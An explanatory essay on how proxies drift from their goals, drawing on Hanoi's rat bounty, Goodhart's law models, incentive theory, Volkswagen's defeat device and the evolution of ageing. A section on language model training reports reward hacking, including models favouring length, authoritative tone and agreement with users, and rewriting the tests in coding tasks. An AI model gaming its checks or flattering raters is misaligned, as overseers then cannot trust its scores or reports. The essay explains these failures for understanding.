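# When proxies drift from their goals: delayed, diffuse and hidden costs, and fast selection among parts

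## What a proxy is and what keeps it close to its goal

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone rewards, or selects by, in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Schools reward test scores because they can't directly measure how much a child has learned. Firms pay bonuses on sales because they can't yet measure the next decade's profit. Many proxies work well for a long time, but others drift from the goal because people pursue them. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have each described this pattern under different names, and all of them care about which circumstances make it likely.

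Hanoi's rat bounty of 1902 is a well-documented example. Plague was spreading from southern China, researchers had recently traced it to rat fleas, and brown rats had colonised the sewers that the French colonial government had built a few years earlier. The historian Michael Vann, who pieced the episode together from archives, told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt the rats underground and went on strike, and that officials offered a bounty on rats. City hall did not want thousands of carcasses, so it asked only for the tails and paid about a penny for each. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he had found the story through a file of daily kill totals, which started at 500, rose into the thousands and passed 20,000 on one day.

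After about three months, officials found live rats without tails outside the city. People were catching rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Villagers in the suburbs had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam). John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, add that when the programme ended, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Vann doesn't mention this ending in either interview.

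The goal, the state of affairs officials wanted to bring about, was a city with fewer rats. The proxy was the number of tails. The colonial government was the principal, the party or process that rewards or selects by the proxy. John and colleagues call the principal the "regulator" and those who respond to the reward "agents". Decoupling begins when further gains on the proxy stop bringing gains on the goal, or bring losses. In Hanoi, another thousand tails eventually meant no fewer rats, and may have meant more once the farms were running. The switch from bodies to tails contributed to the decoupling, since a body at least showed that a rat had died.

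Reducing the number of rats was itself a proxy for preventing plague. The authorities eventually decided that the unpopular measures of quarantine and burning the belongings of the sick worked better than rat-catching. The goal at one level is often a proxy for the goal at the level above.

### Imperfect proxies and decoupling ones

No proxy is exact, but an inexact proxy need not decouple from its goal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) start with the simplest model, in which the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Picking the cases with the highest M favors both high G and high noise, so G is lower than M suggests. No choice of measure avoids this. The selection still raises G, and the principal is better off than without the proxy.

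Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) quantify the difference in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Suppose the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has three times the variance of the error. Among cases where M exceeds a high cutoff m, the expected goal is then about 0.75m. It keeps rising with the cutoff, even though the correlation between M and G within the selected group shrinks towards zero. The paper calls this outcome benign.

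In their second example, the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values turn up far more often than under a bell curve, and large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. As the cutoff m rises, the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is larger when the error's tail is thinner. With b = 3, doubling the cutoff cuts the expected goal to a quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already proved that the error's tail determines whether pushing the proxy further is useless (the weak case) or harmful (the strong case). The intuition, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), is that hard selection increasingly picks out cases in which the error is large and the goal is small by comparison.

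These models select from a fixed set of cases with a fixed spread of errors, so they leave out cases that the proxy itself creates. In Hanoi, for example, people started rat farms because officials had offered a bounty.

The law in those titles goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for control. Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made the new version popular in the 1990s: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant split it into four mechanisms:

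- Regressional: selecting on the proxy also selects for its noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: the principal's own intervention breaks the relation, as when so many windmills go up on a windy site that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, act in ways that break the relation.

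Regressional error is the ordinary imperfection that every proxy has. The other three can make an imperfect proxy decouple from its goal, and they often occur together. Hanoi was an adversarial case, of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a similar (and possibly invented) story about snakes in colonial India.

### Where the pressure comes from and what holds it back

John and colleagues, a team from neuroscience, economics and biology, think it is rarely possible to drop the proxy and reward the goal itself, for three reasons. First, principals can observe only so much. Nobody could run a continuous rat census, and a census would not have told the city whom to pay. Second, principals cannot foresee every consequence of what they reward. Third, they have to choose between options, which in practice means ranking them on a single scale.

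The team argues that a proxy comes under pressure to fail whenever two conditions hold. The first is that the proxy has consequences for those it measures, through pay, promotion, survival or anything else that makes high scorers more common. Larger consequences create stronger pressure. The second is that there are many ways to raise the proxy, some of which don't serve the goal. Killing a sewer rat earned a penny and lowered the rat population, but breeding rats also earned pennies and made the problem worse. Sealing a drain would have lowered the population but earned nothing. A bounty therefore draws effort into breeding as well as the intended killing, and may draw it away from sealing drains. Methods that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort, so a search for easy gains will tend to find them.

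A proxy can arise and be gamed without anyone intending it. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must crawl to the pouch and latch on or die. John and colleagues cite a 1920 observation of 18 newborn opossums reaching a pouch with 13 teats. Crawling speed works as a proxy for health, and the newborns have exceptionally strong forearms. A weak infant that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly.

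The account's first condition is close to a truism. The second assumes that the more tangled the causes in a system, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. John and colleagues call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. They also claim only that proxies are under pressure to fail, not that they always do. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal causally that nobody can fake them. A principal can also lower the stakes by making rewards depend less on the proxy. Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. A repeated result in economic models of such contracts is that the more easily workers can distort a measure, the less of their pay should depend on it. John and colleagues think this is why so many firms pay fixed wages.

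The restraint that John and colleagues stress most is selection on the principal. A mother who keeps the wrong offspring leaves fewer descendants, and a firm whose bonuses reward the wrong things may lose out to its rivals. Where principals face no such test, as in some public institutions, John and colleagues expect failure to last longer and go further. That seems right, but selection ties the proxy only to what the principal needs to survive, which may not be what anyone else wants. A profitable firm can still pollute a river. Selection also takes time, and they allow that some of the failures visible inside companies may not yet have hurt those companies in the market.

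### Correction, and four conditions that bear on it

Hanoi's government stayed in place, but its officials saw that something was wrong with the rat bounty and changed course. Correction, in the broad sense, is any process that detects a gap between proxy and goal and changes the proxy, the incentive or the behaviour. It works against the pressure, but it fails unless someone notices the harm, connects it with the proxy, and has both the power and a reason to act before the damage is done. Hanoi was lucky that the most common fraud was easy to see, because it left live rats without tails. Smuggled rats looked like any others, so if smuggling had been the only fraud, the bounty might have run much longer.

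Four conditions might make decoupling more likely, and three of them mainly weaken correction. The first is low visibility, where visibility is how far people record a harm, trace it to its cause and bring it to someone who can act. The second is long latency, where latency is the time between an act and the appearance of its harm. The reward comes at once, while the evidence against the proxy comes only later. The third is diffuse costs, which are large in total but small for each person or in each observation, so nobody has much reason to object. If the benefits go to a few people, those people have strong reason to defend the proxy.

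The fourth condition, fast lower-level selection, adds pressure toward drift. In lower-level selection, some parts of a system, such as cells in a body or staff in a firm, survive or are copied more than others. Parts that do well by the proxy multiply whether or not the whole system benefits. When this happens faster than selection among whole systems, the restraint that John and colleagues rely on may come too late.

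### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In the first stage of training, pre-training, a program feeds the network stretches of text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The program uses calculus to find which way a tiny change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in that direction, and goes on to the next batch of text. This procedure is called gradient descent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

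Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text well, but that doesn't yet make it a helpful assistant, so developers then use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on those choices to give each answer a single score. The gap between two scores represents how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during training, usually with a penalty if the language model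 drifts far from its starting point.

The other main method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program runs tests on the model's code or checks its final answer to a maths problem against the known answer. Developers adopted this method partly because models kept learning to get higher scores from a reward model without giving better answers.

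The loss, the rating and the check result are all training signals, numbers that determine how the weights change. Each is a proxy for what the developers want, and the principal is the training process together with the developers who run it. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. Some researchers reserve the term for cases where pursuing the score worsens performance on the real goal, which is the harmful form of decoupling. The wider sense also includes unintended tricks that do little harm.

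In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a typical course in which high scores go with good answers early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score tracks surface features that human raters happened to like, such as length, an authoritative tone or agreement with the user. This is the extremal mechanism, which the penalty for drifting is meant to limit. But Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that if rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always some model that incurs little penalty, scores arbitrarily high and still serves the goal badly.

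Automatic checks measure only a small part of a model's work, though they seem more robust because flattery can't sway a program. A check on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that some models have even rewritten the tests in coding tasks.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that developers could usually fix them by changing the objective. Its theorems cover the case where the objective stays fixed. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable system tends towards catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes and captures human preferences imperfectly. With the right limit on the system's capability, the same flawed objective produces something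 of value. A developer who keeps revising the objective falls outside those assumptions, provided that the harm becomes visible while there is still time to revise.

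## Harms the proxy does not record

A principal who keeps revising a proxy can fix its faults, but only after learning about the harm they cause. Harm that is hard to see can go uncorrected for three reasons.

Sometimes nobody measures the harm. Hanoi's officials counted rat tails, but nobody counted the rats still in the sewers. In other cases the harm is recorded but nobody can trace it to a cause. A city might log every asthma attack without knowing how many came from car exhaust. Sometimes the people judged by the proxy know about the harm and hide it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Harm can also be hidden without anyone intending it, for instance when an AI model's answer reads so well that the people rating it miss its errors.

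A harm can be hidden even when it is immediate and concentrated. Volkswagen's cars released their excess pollution at once, and each released so much that tests of two cars were enough to raise the alarm. Late or thinly spread costs can also be visible. A loan that falls due in ten years appears in the accounts today, and a one-cent fee can be printed on every phone bill. Delaying a harm or spreading it thinly can help hide it, because rival explanations accumulate over time and a harm that is tiny in each case takes a large sample to detect. But the remedies differ, since waiting longer or testing more cars in the same laboratory would not have revealed Volkswagen's excess pollution.

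### When a missing feature falls to its floor

It seems obvious that optimising a proxy will damage whatever the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) tried to prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world as a list of features that people care about, such as safety, beauty or income, each measured by a number, with higher always better. Every feature uses limited resources, so only some combinations are possible, and each feature has a minimum value. The proxy depends on some of the features and leaves out at least one. An optimiser then keeps changing the world, within these limits, to raise the proxy.

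They prove that if this process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state where a missing feature is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly frees some resources and leaves the proxy unchanged. The optimiser can then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which raises the proxy. So the proxy wasn't at its maximum, and the process can't have settled there. The optimiser lowers the missing feature only because it can use the resources elsewhere.

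Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four squared features at 100. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the total across all four features rises at first, then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two features they reward.

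A feature at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, though, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. To show when people end up worse off, they add a condition called compactness. It concerns the set of feasible states, ignoring the floors, whose true value (value by the goal itself) is at or above a given level. For every level, this set must include its own boundary and must not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world too far in one direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. They show that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided the floor on a missing feature is low enough.

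The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In a small example, true value is the sum of two features, x and y, say happiness and beauty, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. True value is highest when both features are about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Maximizing x instead drives y to zero. Since 2^0 is 1, that leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

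Whether this counts as a loss depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, and Neth finds it too weak in this sense. The second case avoids a loss because y can't fall below zero. If y could fall to −3, x would gain less than 0.1, and true value would end near 1.3. The theorem shows that optimisation would be ruinous if the floors were low enough, but it doesn't show whether they are.

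Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any scale of value with a lower limit. If value has a lower limit, every state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the floors are set aside. Neth reruns the example with the total x + y passed through an S-shaped curve, so that true value always lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. The optimiser still ends in the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3), but compactness now fails. Compactness is therefore a poor guide to when proxies do harm, because whether it holds depends on the choice of scale.

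Neth proposes two replacements that are unaffected by such a change of scale. Minimal Balance requires that in the best feasible states, at least one missing feature is above its floor. When it holds, pushing the proxy to its maximum can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some missing feature starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. When it holds, pushing the proxy to its maximum leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either start, because y is 3.32 in the best state, but it satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3).

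Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the existing world is at least somewhat well-rounded. This is easier to believe of a decent school than of a failing one. Where the status quo is poor, or has already neglected the feature the proxy omits, even a crude proxy may well be an improvement.

Both conditions concern where optimisation ends, but the route matters too. Suppose the optimiser starts at (2, 2) and leaves y unchanged until the budget runs out. Then x rises to 4 and the total reaches 6. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of x reduces y from 2 to 0, so the total falls to 4.25. That is still above the initial total of 4, but decoupling has occurred along the way, and the principal would have done far better by stopping when x reached 4.

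So a blind spot causes harm only under further conditions. The missing feature has to compete with the measured ones for money, time or another resource. It must be able to fall, and matter enough that gains elsewhere don't make up for the loss. Someone also has to optimise the proxy hard enough for the loss to appear. A school that rewards test scores, for example, doesn't lose its playground unless it needs the land or the time. Neth adds that outside events may keep the optimiser from driving the missing feature to its lowest level, though it would be unwise to count on them.

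### How hard to push a partial measure

The optimiser in that model pushes the proxy as far as it can, but an employer can choose how hard to push by tying more or less of a worker's pay to the measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked how strong the reward should be when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Their running example was the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, reasoning and writing.

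In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on measured performance in each. The worker increases effort on a task until the commission for one more unit only just makes up for the added fatigue and lost time. In symbols, αᵢ = Cᵢ, where αᵢ is the commission on task i and Cᵢ is the burden on the worker of one more unit of effort there. The tasks are linked because that burden usually depends on the worker's other tasks. For example, an hour of drilling makes it harder to find another hour for any task.

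Now let task 1 be basic skills, which the employer can measure, and task 2 reasoning, which nobody can. The best commission on task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which more effort on one task raises the cost of more effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the cost of more effort on each task rises as the worker does more of it. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of reasoning a teacher drops for each extra unit of drill, so the numerator is the value of more drill minus the value of the reasoning it displaces. The denominator reduces the commission further when the measure is noisy (σ² is the variance of the noise) and the worker dislikes uncertain pay (r measures how much).

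Without noise, if a unit of drill is worth 10, a unit of reasoning is worth 12, and each unit of drill displaces half a unit of reasoning, the best commission is 10 − 6, or 4. If reasoning were worth 20, the best commission would be zero, even with a perfectly accurate test. If it were worth more than that, under the formula, the employer would charge teachers for drilling. Where practice in basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay more for test scores than if reasoning didn't exist. In that case, failing to measure reasoning does no harm, because drill improves it.

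Holmström and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and to be careful and helpful, but can easily check only whether the work is on time. The builder can move effort freely between the two, and without some care the job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time would pull all the builder's effort away from care, so a fixed price is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. If the builder did nothing without a bonus, a fixed price would achieve little.

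The same model would explain why franchisees and company managers in American fast food had such different incentives. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, though the restaurants were otherwise much alike. A franchisee who lets a restaurant run down bears the loss when selling it, but a salaried manager doesn't, so a bonus on this year's sales would draw the manager's attention away from upkeep and reputation. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), mentions the economist Oliver Williamson's alternative explanation for fixed pay inside firms, that performance measures are less trustworthy there than in the market.

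A measure can also err by counting things that have no value. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) sorts measures by risk, which comes from noise, and distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what the principal values. A measure is distorted if it leaves out something useful or counts something useless. Averaging more readings of the same measure reduces the noise but not the distortion.

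*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) sets out Baker's geometric account of distortion. One arrow represents how much each task contributes to the goal, and another represents how much each task adds to the measure. The smaller the angle between the arrows, the better the measure, whatever their lengths. If the tasks are independent and equally hard for the worker, and the worker doesn't mind risk, the principal can still obtain a share of the best possible gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle.

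Suppose only task 1 has value, but the measure counts tasks 1 and 2 equally. The arrows for value and the measure are then 45 degrees apart, and the squared cosine of that angle is one half. Let the cost of each task be half the square of the effort on it. An ideal arrangement gets one unit of effort on task 1, worth 1 and costing 0.5, for a gain of 0.5. If the principal pays 1 for each unit of measured output, the worker puts one unit of effort into each task. The work on task 1 is still worth 1, but the two tasks together cost 1, so there is no gain. At half that rate of pay, the gain is 0.25, the most the principal can achieve with this measure.

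Holmström reads the Wells Fargo scandal this way. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer and measured their performance daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The sham accounts raised the measure but earned the bank only about $2.6 million. They led to $185 million in penalties.

Budde points out that the angle between the measure and the goal is misleading when doing one task makes another easier, because the outcome depends on the effort the measure actually induces. In his example, the same 45-degree measure captures three quarters of the possible gain instead of half. A proxy that looks badly distorted may therefore do less damage than its angle suggests, and the only way to know is to understand how the tasks affect each other.

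### How Volkswagen hid the exhaust

The teachers had a blind spot because reasoning is hard to test, but nitrogen oxides in car exhaust are easy to measure, and American regulators did measure them. To sell a model in the United States, a manufacturer had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the results of a standard laboratory test, with a description of every device that altered the emission controls. The goal was cleaner air, the proxy was the laboratory result, and the reward was permission to sell.

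Much stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides came fully into force for model year 2007. In a plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen accepted that supervisors in engine development had realised they couldn't build a diesel that both met the new limits and attracted enough American buyers. Selling diesels in America was an important goal for the company, which marketed the cars as "clean diesel". According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

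The cars really were clean in the laboratory, so a more precise laboratory test would not have caught this. The harm became visible when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported on three cars, two of them Volkswagens. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the project at about $69,000. Volkswagen later agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

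The road tests showed that the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but not why. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet, quoting the criminal complaint, reports that regulators repeatedly asked the company about the gap, and that an employee in direct contact with them knew the reason but gave false answers. The Justice Department announced that the company's convictions included obstruction of justice for destroying documents. The engineers' report is dated May 2014, and EPA issued its formal notice of violation sixteen months later, in September 2015.

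### Would more measurement solve it?

The road tests make a good case for measuring more. Under the general principle from Holmström's work, a further signal is worth having, even if it is imprecise, when it provides information about what the agent did that the existing signals don't. Traffic, hills and weather make a road test messier than a laboratory one, but the road tests detected what the laboratory tests could not. An accurate signal is useless if it adds no such information. For example, if a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, an insurer who knows there was a burglary learns nothing more about the precautions from the size of the loss.

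Adding measures to a proxy can help even when they don't cover everything. Suppose the four features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender all start at 4, for a total of 16, and can't fall below zero. Maximizing the sum of two features lowers the total to about 14.1, while adding a third feature to the proxy raises it to about 17.3, although the fourth still drops to zero. But this gain relies on the four being equally important. If the fourth mattered three times as much as each of the others, the total would start at 24, and the three-feature proxy would lower it to about 17.3.

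Principals can also change what they measure as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a principal can get steady improvement by updating the proxy so that it always contains the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. The optimiser must move slowly between updates and not waste resources. Another version of their method reaches the best possible state if features outside the proxy stay constant. Neth objects that the principal would have to know how much every feature matters at every point, including features that nobody can measure, and would then hardly need a proxy.

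Recording a harm more fully doesn't identify its cause. True value may fall because of a natural disaster or an adversary while the proxy is doing some good. Comparison helps, because an employer who judges a salesperson against others in the same market removes the effect of luck they share. But Holmström warns that workers compared this way may stop helping each other, or may collude.

Once the principal starts paying for the new measure, agents direct effort toward it and find ways to game it. Holmström and Milgrom's formula gives a reason not to base pay on some measures, however accurate they are, but these can still serve as checks. In Atlanta, where test scores had serious consequences for schools, extraordinary rises and falls in the scores within a single year revealed the cheating. Investigators found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and held 178 teachers and school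 principals responsible. EPA also announced, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, that it would add screening for software like Volkswagen's to its routine checks.

Neth's most practical suggestion requires much less information. The principal optimises the best available proxy, watches whether things in general are getting better or worse, stops when they get worse, and looks for a better proxy. In the example that begins at (2, 2), a principal who stopped at the first decline would keep a total of 6 instead of ending at 4.25. This doesn't require measuring y, but the principal must notice the decline as it happens. Neth concedes that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, in which case the principal would see nothing wrong and keep optimising.

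## How delay weakens correction

Latency, the time between an act and the appearance of its harm, is easy to confuse with uncertainty, discounting or irreversibility. A harm can be late but certain, like losing a home when a twenty-year lease runs out, or immediate but uncertain, like a loss at roulette. Noise in short-run results sometimes helps in the long run by weakening selection for quick gains. Discounting means giving later outcomes less weight, but latency doesn't depend on how people weigh outcomes, since someone who cares about 2060 as much as about today still can't observe it. A harm is irreversible if no one can undo it once it appears. Scurvy takes a month or more to develop in someone who eats no vitamin C but clears up quickly with treatment, whereas a dropped vase breaks immediately and permanently. Latency is worst when the harm is also irreversible, because correction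 then comes too late for everyone already exposed.

### Acting on an old state

A principal who responds to today's harm is responding to what people did some time ago. Suppose exposure to a harmful product grows by 10% a year, and each year's exposure causes harm 25 years later. When the first harm appears, annual exposure is 1.1^25, or almost eleven, times its starting level. The product still looks like a minor problem because the harm reflects only the first year's exposure. Total exposure by then is about 98 times the first year's, and nearly all of its effects are still to come. If everyone stopped using the product that day, the yearly harm would keep rising for another 24 years, to almost ten times its first level. Cigarette use, for example, spread widely before its harm showed.

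The multiple is (1 + g)^L, where g is the growth rate and L the latency. Halving the latency in the example cuts the multiple from almost eleven to about 3.3. With growth of 3% a year it would be about two, and with no growth it would be one, though 25 years of harm would still be on the way. Growth matters because whatever is rewarded tends to become more common. The example uses a single latency, but real latencies vary from person to person, so the earliest cases can give warning long before the typical one if somebody is looking for them.

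Delay can also make a correction overshoot. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares hammering a nail with ordering dinner. Someone with a hammer can keep hitting the nail until it no longer sticks out, because each blow takes effect at once. A diner who followed the same rule, ordering whenever still hungry, would order another meal each time the waiter passed and stop only when the first one arrived. The diner also has to consider the meals already ordered. A principal who keeps tightening a rule because the harm hasn't fallen yet makes the same mistake. A principal can just as easily make the opposite mistake and give up on a remedy that was about to work.

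### Giving credit across the gap

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the task of tracing a late result to the act that caused it the credit assignment problem.

A reinforcement learning program often judges an action by its discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward k steps away has weight γ^k. With γ at 0.99, which sounds patient, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. A harm at that distance would have to be some 23,000 times as large as an immediate gain to cancel it. Designers often discount because it makes learning more stable, even when they care just as much about the later rewards. In that case the discounted return is itself a proxy for the total.

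Setting γ to 1 restores the full weight, but the learner must then find the effect of one act in a total that many other acts also affect. Suppose the act lowers the total by 1, and each step in between adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The combined standard deviation is about 3 over 10 steps and about 32 over 1,000. The number of trials needed to detect the effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a gap 100 times as long needs about 100 times as many trials, each lasting 100 times as long.

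*Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* used computer simulations of firms and found that the complexity of a firm's learning task grows exponentially with the length of the delay. The firm's present situation depends on every past decision whose effects have yet to arrive. A firm that picks one of three options each month has 9 possible recent histories if the delay is two months, but 59,049 if it is ten. This exponential growth is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because a firm can study the effects of separate decisions one at a time when those effects add up.

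A common response to delay is to reward an early sign of the outcome, such as the rating people give an AI model's advice as soon as they have read it. This shortens the delay, but the early sign is another proxy.

### Why selection barely acts on late harm

Most animals deteriorate with age, even though natural selection has had far longer than any firm to remove harmful traits. The biologist Peter Medawar explained this with a thought experiment, which Giaimo (2021) reconstructs in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*. In it, an experimenter replaces test tubes that break by accident. The tubes never age, so an old one is as sound as a new one and contributes as much to future generations. But there are fewer old ones, because they have been at risk for longer. If a tenth of the tubes break each year, about 12% reach the age of 20 and only 0.5% reach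 50. A hereditary defect that appears at 50 therefore affects very little of the population's reproduction, and selection against it is very weak. Such defects can accumulate until a population that did not age begins to do so. Medawar also had Huntington's disease in mind. It is always fatal, but as *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* explains, it typically begins during or after the child-bearing years, so selection has not removed the gene variant responsible.

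Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, went further and argued that selection can favour a late harm if the same gene brings an early benefit. He wrote the gene's overall effect on fitness as

W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂)…

Each m is the size of one effect, positive or negative, and each p is the share of an individual's expected reproduction that the effect touches. Suppose a gene improves fitness by 5% from birth, when p is 1, and worsens it by 40% in old age, when p is 0.1. W is then 1.05 × 0.96, or about 1.008, so the gene spreads. Williams's hypothetical example was a mutation that helps harden the bones of the young and later hardens the arteries. Selection would then favour other genes that suppress the damage to the arteries, but this selection would weaken as the damage shrank, so the repair would probably never be complete. Genetic evidence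 from people supports the general idea. According to *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases*, gene variants that bring on early puberty or early pregnancy in women also speed up frailty, diabetes and dementia.

Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, put the decline into a formula. A small change in the death rate at age a alters the population's growth rate in proportion to the sum of

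l(x) × b(x) × e^(−rx)

over all ages x from a onwards. Here l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, b(x) is the birth rate at that age, and r is the population's growth rate. The last factor is there because in a growing population a later birth makes up a smaller share of the total. It has the same form as the discount in reinforcement learning, with e^(−r) in place of γ. The sum stays constant until reproduction begins, then falls, and reaches zero when reproduction ends.

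Taken literally and applied only to women, this claim predicts a sharp rise in deaths at menopause. *Why Men Matter* points out that mortality instead climbs gradually, and that even among hunter-gatherers, 31% of people live past 55. Part of the explanation is that older men father children. Another part may be care for descendants, which kept selection acting on survival after reproduction had stopped in simulations by Pang (2020, *On age-specific selection and extensive lifespan beyond menopause*). Pavard and Metcalf (2007, *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics*) estimated that selection does act against gene variants that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, mostly late in life. Giaimo adds that some other measures of the force of selection don't always fall with age. These findings qualify the claim but don't overturn it, because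 most of them concern late harms that still reduce the number or success of someone's descendants.

A harm that comes late in life reduces reproduction less than an early one, so weaker selection against it is not an error. It counts as drift only when measured against a different goal, such as a long and healthy life.

Selection is also too slow to guide a person's daily choices. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on John and colleagues' article, argues that people must therefore rely on reward, which evolution has shaped but which can become outdated. A gene that makes alcohol less attractive has spread in some populations, for example, but such corrections take generations. Ainslie claims that addictions work through the same reward process in the brain as adaptive choices and differ only in their time course. An addiction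 produces a temporary preference, and in his view a goal is whatever survives such preferences.

One explanation for temporary preferences is that people discount hyperbolically. In the usual formula, a reward of size A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, a person might choose between 50 on Friday and 100 the following Monday. Ten days before that Friday, the rewards are worth about 4.5 and 7.1, so the person plans to wait for Monday. On Friday they are worth 50 and 25, so the person takes the 50. With a constant discount factor, the preference would never switch. The other explanation Ainslie discusses is that emotion or a drug causes a burst of appetite that people fail to foresee.

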